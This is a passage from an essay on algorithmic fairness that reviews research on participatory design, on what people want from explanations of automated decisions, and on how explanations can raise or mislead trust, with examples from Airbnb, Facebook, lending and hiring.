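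Many of the people a system affects never use it. Court officials, for example, use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Woodruff's advice to include marginalized people in user testing doesn't help these defendants, because the officials are the users. Her advice to work with community groups matters more for systems like these, because advocates can speak for defendants.

### Work, consultation or justice

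Sloane and her co-authors worry about "participation-washing", in which involving the public makes a project look legitimate without changing who holds power. They distinguish three forms of participation. Participation as work means producing training data by labeling images, solving the puzzles that prove a user is human, or clicking around a website, often without pay or even knowing about it. Participation as consultation means short projects in which designers ask people for their views. Participation as justice requires a long-term partnership that benefits both sides, in which designers work with people instead of designing for them.

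The user studies and testing that Woodruff calls for are forms of consultation. Her own workshops were a careful example, and she paid the participants properly. She also calls for joint work with community groups, which could lead to either consultation or justice, depending on how long the work lasts and whether the groups can change the outcome. Airbnb's partnerships have lasted for years, but Airbnb makes the decisions. The plaintiffs who sued Facebook arguably came closer to justice, which for Sloane and her colleagues includes activism and resistance by people whom a technology may harm. But the plaintiffs got their right to test the platform by suing the company, which isn't the kind of collaboration Woodruff meant.

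Consultation also has practical weaknesses. Companies may avoid lasting partnerships because of the cost or to protect trade secrets, and experts often don't know how to run a participatory process or whom to invite. Some cities require builders to hold public workshops before they grant a permit, and Sloane and her co-authors warn that these workshops can become a performance in which nobody acts on what residents say.

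They also think participation fits badly with the way technology companies grow. A company may consult people while developing a product, then sell it in places where it consulted nobody, because each new round of consultation costs money. Woodruff found that opinions depend on context, which makes this problem worse. The views of 44 people in the San Francisco Bay Area on a newspaper's job ads may be a poor guide to the views of people in Alabama, let alone India.

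Sloane and her colleagues say that design justice in a company is almost an oxymoron, which seems too pessimistic. Their paper illustrates its argument with examples but does not test whether participation improves a system. Black guests had a larger share of their bookings confirmed in 2023 than in 2021, even though Airbnb kept control throughout. Still, *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) repeats the warning about companies, citing earlier work on how they can co-opt participation and how easily people mistake being included for having a say.

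Sloane and her co-authors want companies to ask for consent before using people's labor, let them opt out, pay those who take part, and set aside a budget for consulting people again as a product spreads. They also propose a public database of failed participation projects. Burrell and colleagues suggest telling users what effect their feedback had. They point to Wikipedia, where automated programs carry out more than 3,000 tasks. Anyone can message a program's owner, and an owner who doesn't respond can lose the account and have the program disabled.

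Few companies would give outsiders that much power over their software. The Berkeley panel also raised the idea of making some teams answerable to users instead of shareholders, and of judging them by something other than the number of daily users. That would help with the problem Yan's engineers described, where fairness work lost out to the metrics their companies considered important. Even excellent advice from a community group can change nothing if the engineers who receive it have no reason to spend time on it.

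## What should companies tell people about how their systems work?

Public pressure could give engineers a reason to address algorithmic unfairness, but people can't object to it unless they know about it. Most participants in the 2018 study had never heard of it. Woodruff and colleagues also cite earlier research in which some Facebook users didn't realize that an algorithm selected the posts in their feed, and some thought their friends and family were responsible for which posts appeared.

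The participants knew a lot about unfairness in general, and a few had turned off their location history to avoid racial profiling. But many imagined systems simple enough to check by hand, and they rarely or never mentioned technical causes of unfairness, such as a system that is less accurate for one group than another. Someone who thinks the programmers are the problem will ask a company to hire differently, and may not think to ask what data the system learned from.

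An example with invented numbers shows how the small statistical gaps that most participants accepted can add up. Suppose 100,000 men and 100,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs and must pass five automated screens in a row. Each screen passes 80 percent of the men who reach it and 76 percent of the women. After five screens, about 32,800 men remain (100,000 × 0.8⁵) but only about 25,400 women. The women are 23 percent less likely to get through, but a rejected woman couldn't tell this from her own result.

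Woodruff and her co-authors hoped the workshops would inform communication with users, but they didn't conclude that companies have a duty to explain their systems, though a reader might infer one from the findings.

The researchers' respect for participants' own knowledge suggests that communication should run both ways. An engineer can explain that search suggestions reflect what other people type, but a company that only gives explanations won't hear from a parent what it would mean for their young Black son to look up a boy like himself and see the word "thug".

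### What people want from an explanation

Woodruff later studied explanations directly in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020), which reports on five workshops with 60 people in November and December 2019. Two were in Germany and one each in Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants varied in age, income, education and ethnicity, so this was not a study of marginalized groups. The team used outside facilities and revealed the sponsor only at the end, to those who asked, so participants' politeness toward Google is less of a worry than in the 2018 study.

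Each workshop lasted three hours and began with about an hour on AI and how organizations use it to make decisions. The participants then discussed hypothetical systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit, and recognizing faces for the police. In each case they chose among three systems. One followed written rules, was right 75 percent of the time and came with a full explanation. Another used conventional machine learning, was right 85 percent of the time and came with a partial explanation. The last used deep learning and was right 95 percent of the time, but came with no explanation. (For the police system, the choice was between accuracy and the chance to appeal or have outsiders check the system.) The researchers admit that they sometimes exaggerated this trade-off to get people talking.

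Participants wanted explanations mainly so that they could act on them. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American said. Others wanted to know how to raise a credit score or improve a job application. Explanations could also expose discrimination, show respect for the person concerned, and help doctors learn from a machine's diagnosis.

Participants sometimes saw little need for an explanation. A driver who has run a red light knows the reason for the fine, and some people doubted they would understand a technical explanation anyway. For strokes, accuracy often mattered more, since a good explanation is little comfort "if you're already in a casket". A British participant thought an employer would want accuracy while a job applicant would want an explanation. Woodruff and colleagues conclude that making a system perform worse so that it can be explained is not always the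 right choice.

Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but too rigid for anything that needed judgment. A Finnish participant doubted that it could tell whether an applicant would suit a team, and worried about it becoming "a cold, technical decision-maker". The workshops may have encouraged this view, because participants had just learned about systems that follow fixed rules. They also took place three years before ChatGPT was released. A chatbot can now process a long explanation about a hospital bill, but it can't approve a loan on that basis unless the lender has authorized it to.

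People worried even about consistency, which is usually a selling point of automation. One German participant said that if every employer used the same system, it wouldn't matter whether he or she sent a hundred applications or a thousand. Two Americans pointed out that you can get two different answers by calling a credit card company twice. Another preferred the least accurate face recognition system, because the police would be less likely to treat its matches as evidence.

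### A refused loan

Those callers valued what the researchers call negotiability, the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. This is different from getting an explanation or contesting a mistake.

Suppose a bank's system rejects a woman's loan application because its records show three missed credit card payments in the past year. The bank could explain the decision by telling her this, but a better explanation would also include what would change the decision, such as a year of on-time payments. If one of the missed payments belongs to another customer with the same name, she can contest the decision, and the bank will correct the record and apply the same rule again.

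But perhaps the record is right, and she missed the payments because her child fell out of a tree and the medical bills took all her money, an example one of the American participants gave. The system has applied its rule correctly, so she has no error to point to. She needs somebody with the authority to consider what happened and lend her the money anyway.

She might also object to the rule. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that people can contest decisions properly only if explanations also cover why an organization built and deployed the system. Here the bank would have to explain why it treats all missed payments alike, whatever caused them. Unlike an exception for this customer, a better rule would help everyone in her position.

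Negotiability can make decisions inconsistent and biased. One American participant spoke fondly of an Old West bank manager who would lend to people because he knew their families. Such a manager doesn't know every family, and he may well prefer those who resemble his own. Woodruff and her co-authors acknowledge that institutions often automate decisions to remove this kind of inconsistency and bias. Airbnb tried to narrow its booking gap partly by giving hosts less discretion. A bank that allows exceptions should at least record them and check which groups receive them, because otherwise they may go mostly to people who are good at asking.

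### Does explanation raise trust?

On average, people trust AI systems slightly more when the systems are more explainable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means that differences in explainability account for only about 4 percent of the variation in trust. The studies covered very different systems and kinds of explanation, so explaining may have helped a lot in some cases and backfired in others.

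An experiment on grading shows both. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people in an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to allow for harsh or careless graders. Each learner saw one of three versions of the result and answered questions about trust, and Kizilcec combined the answers into a score from 0 to 6.

| What the learner saw | Trust if the grade was lower than expected | Trust otherwise |
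|---|---|---|
| The final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the algorithm adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus the original grades from peers | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed learners, trust was highest with a moderate amount of information and lower with less or more. For everyone else, the amount made no clear difference. Kizilcec suggests that the original grades either confused the disappointed learners or drew their attention back to the result they disliked. The groups were small, and the explanation presented the adjustment as a correction for bias, which is reassuring in itself. Still, people who are refused credit are the most likely to want an explanation of the decision, so companies should test their explanations on them.

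The kind of information matters too. In *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising* (2018), Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues showed 32 Facebook users how advertisers targeted them. Participants read the explanations attached to their own ads, looked through the interests Facebook had inferred about them, and used Facebook's tools to target an imaginary ad at people like themselves. Only five had known that ads came with explanations.

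Vague explanations, such as saying an ad was based on browsing activity, confused 20 of the participants, and six suspected that advertisers were being vague on purpose. Most preferred to be told which facts about them had led to the ad, unless the details felt "creepy". When they wrote explanations themselves, some left out facts they had just used to choose the audience. One man targeted people by age, taste in music, income and whether they rented their homes, but his explanation mentioned only age and music.

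That is a problem for fairness, because a person would need a detail like income to notice that an advertiser was steering poorer people toward worse offers. Eslami and her co-authors warn that a satisfying explanation can be misleading or even false.

Seeing the inferred interests also changed what people thought of the technology. At first, many made excuses for Facebook's errors. One participant eventually worked out that Facebook had listed kayaking because of Kayak, a travel app. By the end, 26 of the 32 participants had realized that the system was less clever than they had assumed, which Eslami and colleagues call "algorithm disillusionment". One participant, who had said that "their robots know me", later laughed and decided that maybe they weren't so smart. Participants often became less afraid as well, and they probably trusted the system's judgment less, with good reason.

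### When trust is misplaced

An explanation can also make people trust a system that they should reject. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a deliberately unfair model to predict who would pass the bar exam, the test that qualifies lawyers. It failed every Black man and passed everyone else. It was still right 93.7 percent of the time, because most candidates pass. (Simply passing everybody would have been right 94.8 percent of the time.)

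The 83 participants judged eight candidates. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and the model's prediction. Another also saw figures on the model's accuracy. The last group saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The information was all accurate, but it didn't show how the model worked.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 83 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent in the other groups, and they trusted it more than those who saw the least. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem involving race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody worked out that the model used only race and gender. The extra information did not significantly change ratings of gender bias or of the model's ethics in general. The study is small, but its results are a clear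 reason not to judge an explanation by how much trust it produces. Participants in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) often treated "understandable" decisions as "fair" ones, which suggests one reason that trust can be misleading.

Honesty about unfairness can also reduce trust. The 2018 participants became angry when they learned what algorithms could do, and some felt let down by a company they had trusted. If they had trusted it because they didn't know, losing that trust was reasonable. A company that cares about fairness only as a way to keep users' trust might therefore prefer to say nothing.

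Silence is risky, however. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Martin Reimann and Oliver Schilke found that people who admitted using AI were trusted less. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that their findings also suggest that being exposed later damages trust even more. Admitting to using AI is much milder than admitting that a product discriminates, so this is only a rough guide to what a company should expect.

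### When and where to explain

It is hard to learn how an algorithm works right after being denied a loan or losing income. *Advancing Explainability Through AI Literacy and Design Resources* (Kelley and Woodruff, 2023) gives the example of Navigator, a fictional boating app that pays users a share of the advertising revenue from routes they post. The app suspends a kayaker's most profitable route over safety concerns while she is out on the water. At that moment she needs the reason for the suspension and a way to contest it rather than a general explanation of machine learning.

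Kelley and Woodruff suggest that when someone first uses a feature, the app could describe the mistakes it tends to make, while help pages, videos and school lessons could cover AI more generally. They compare AI literacy to financial literacy, where people don't need to understand every detail of the markets but should know how interest rates affect their debts. Their checklist for product teams has 22 items, including whether humans can override the system's decisions and how the product makes money. Their approach would help with the unfamiliarity that Woodruff found in 2018. Kelley and Woodruff report that workshop participants liked the materials, but offer no evidence on whether users of the resulting products understood more.

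Even a well-informed user sees only her own results. The women who failed the five screens could each receive an honest, clear and well-timed explanation and still not discover the gap, because it appears only when someone compares their results with the men's. To reveal such gaps, a company has to publish its results by group, as Airbnb does for bookings, or let outsiders test its system, as Facebook agreed to do.
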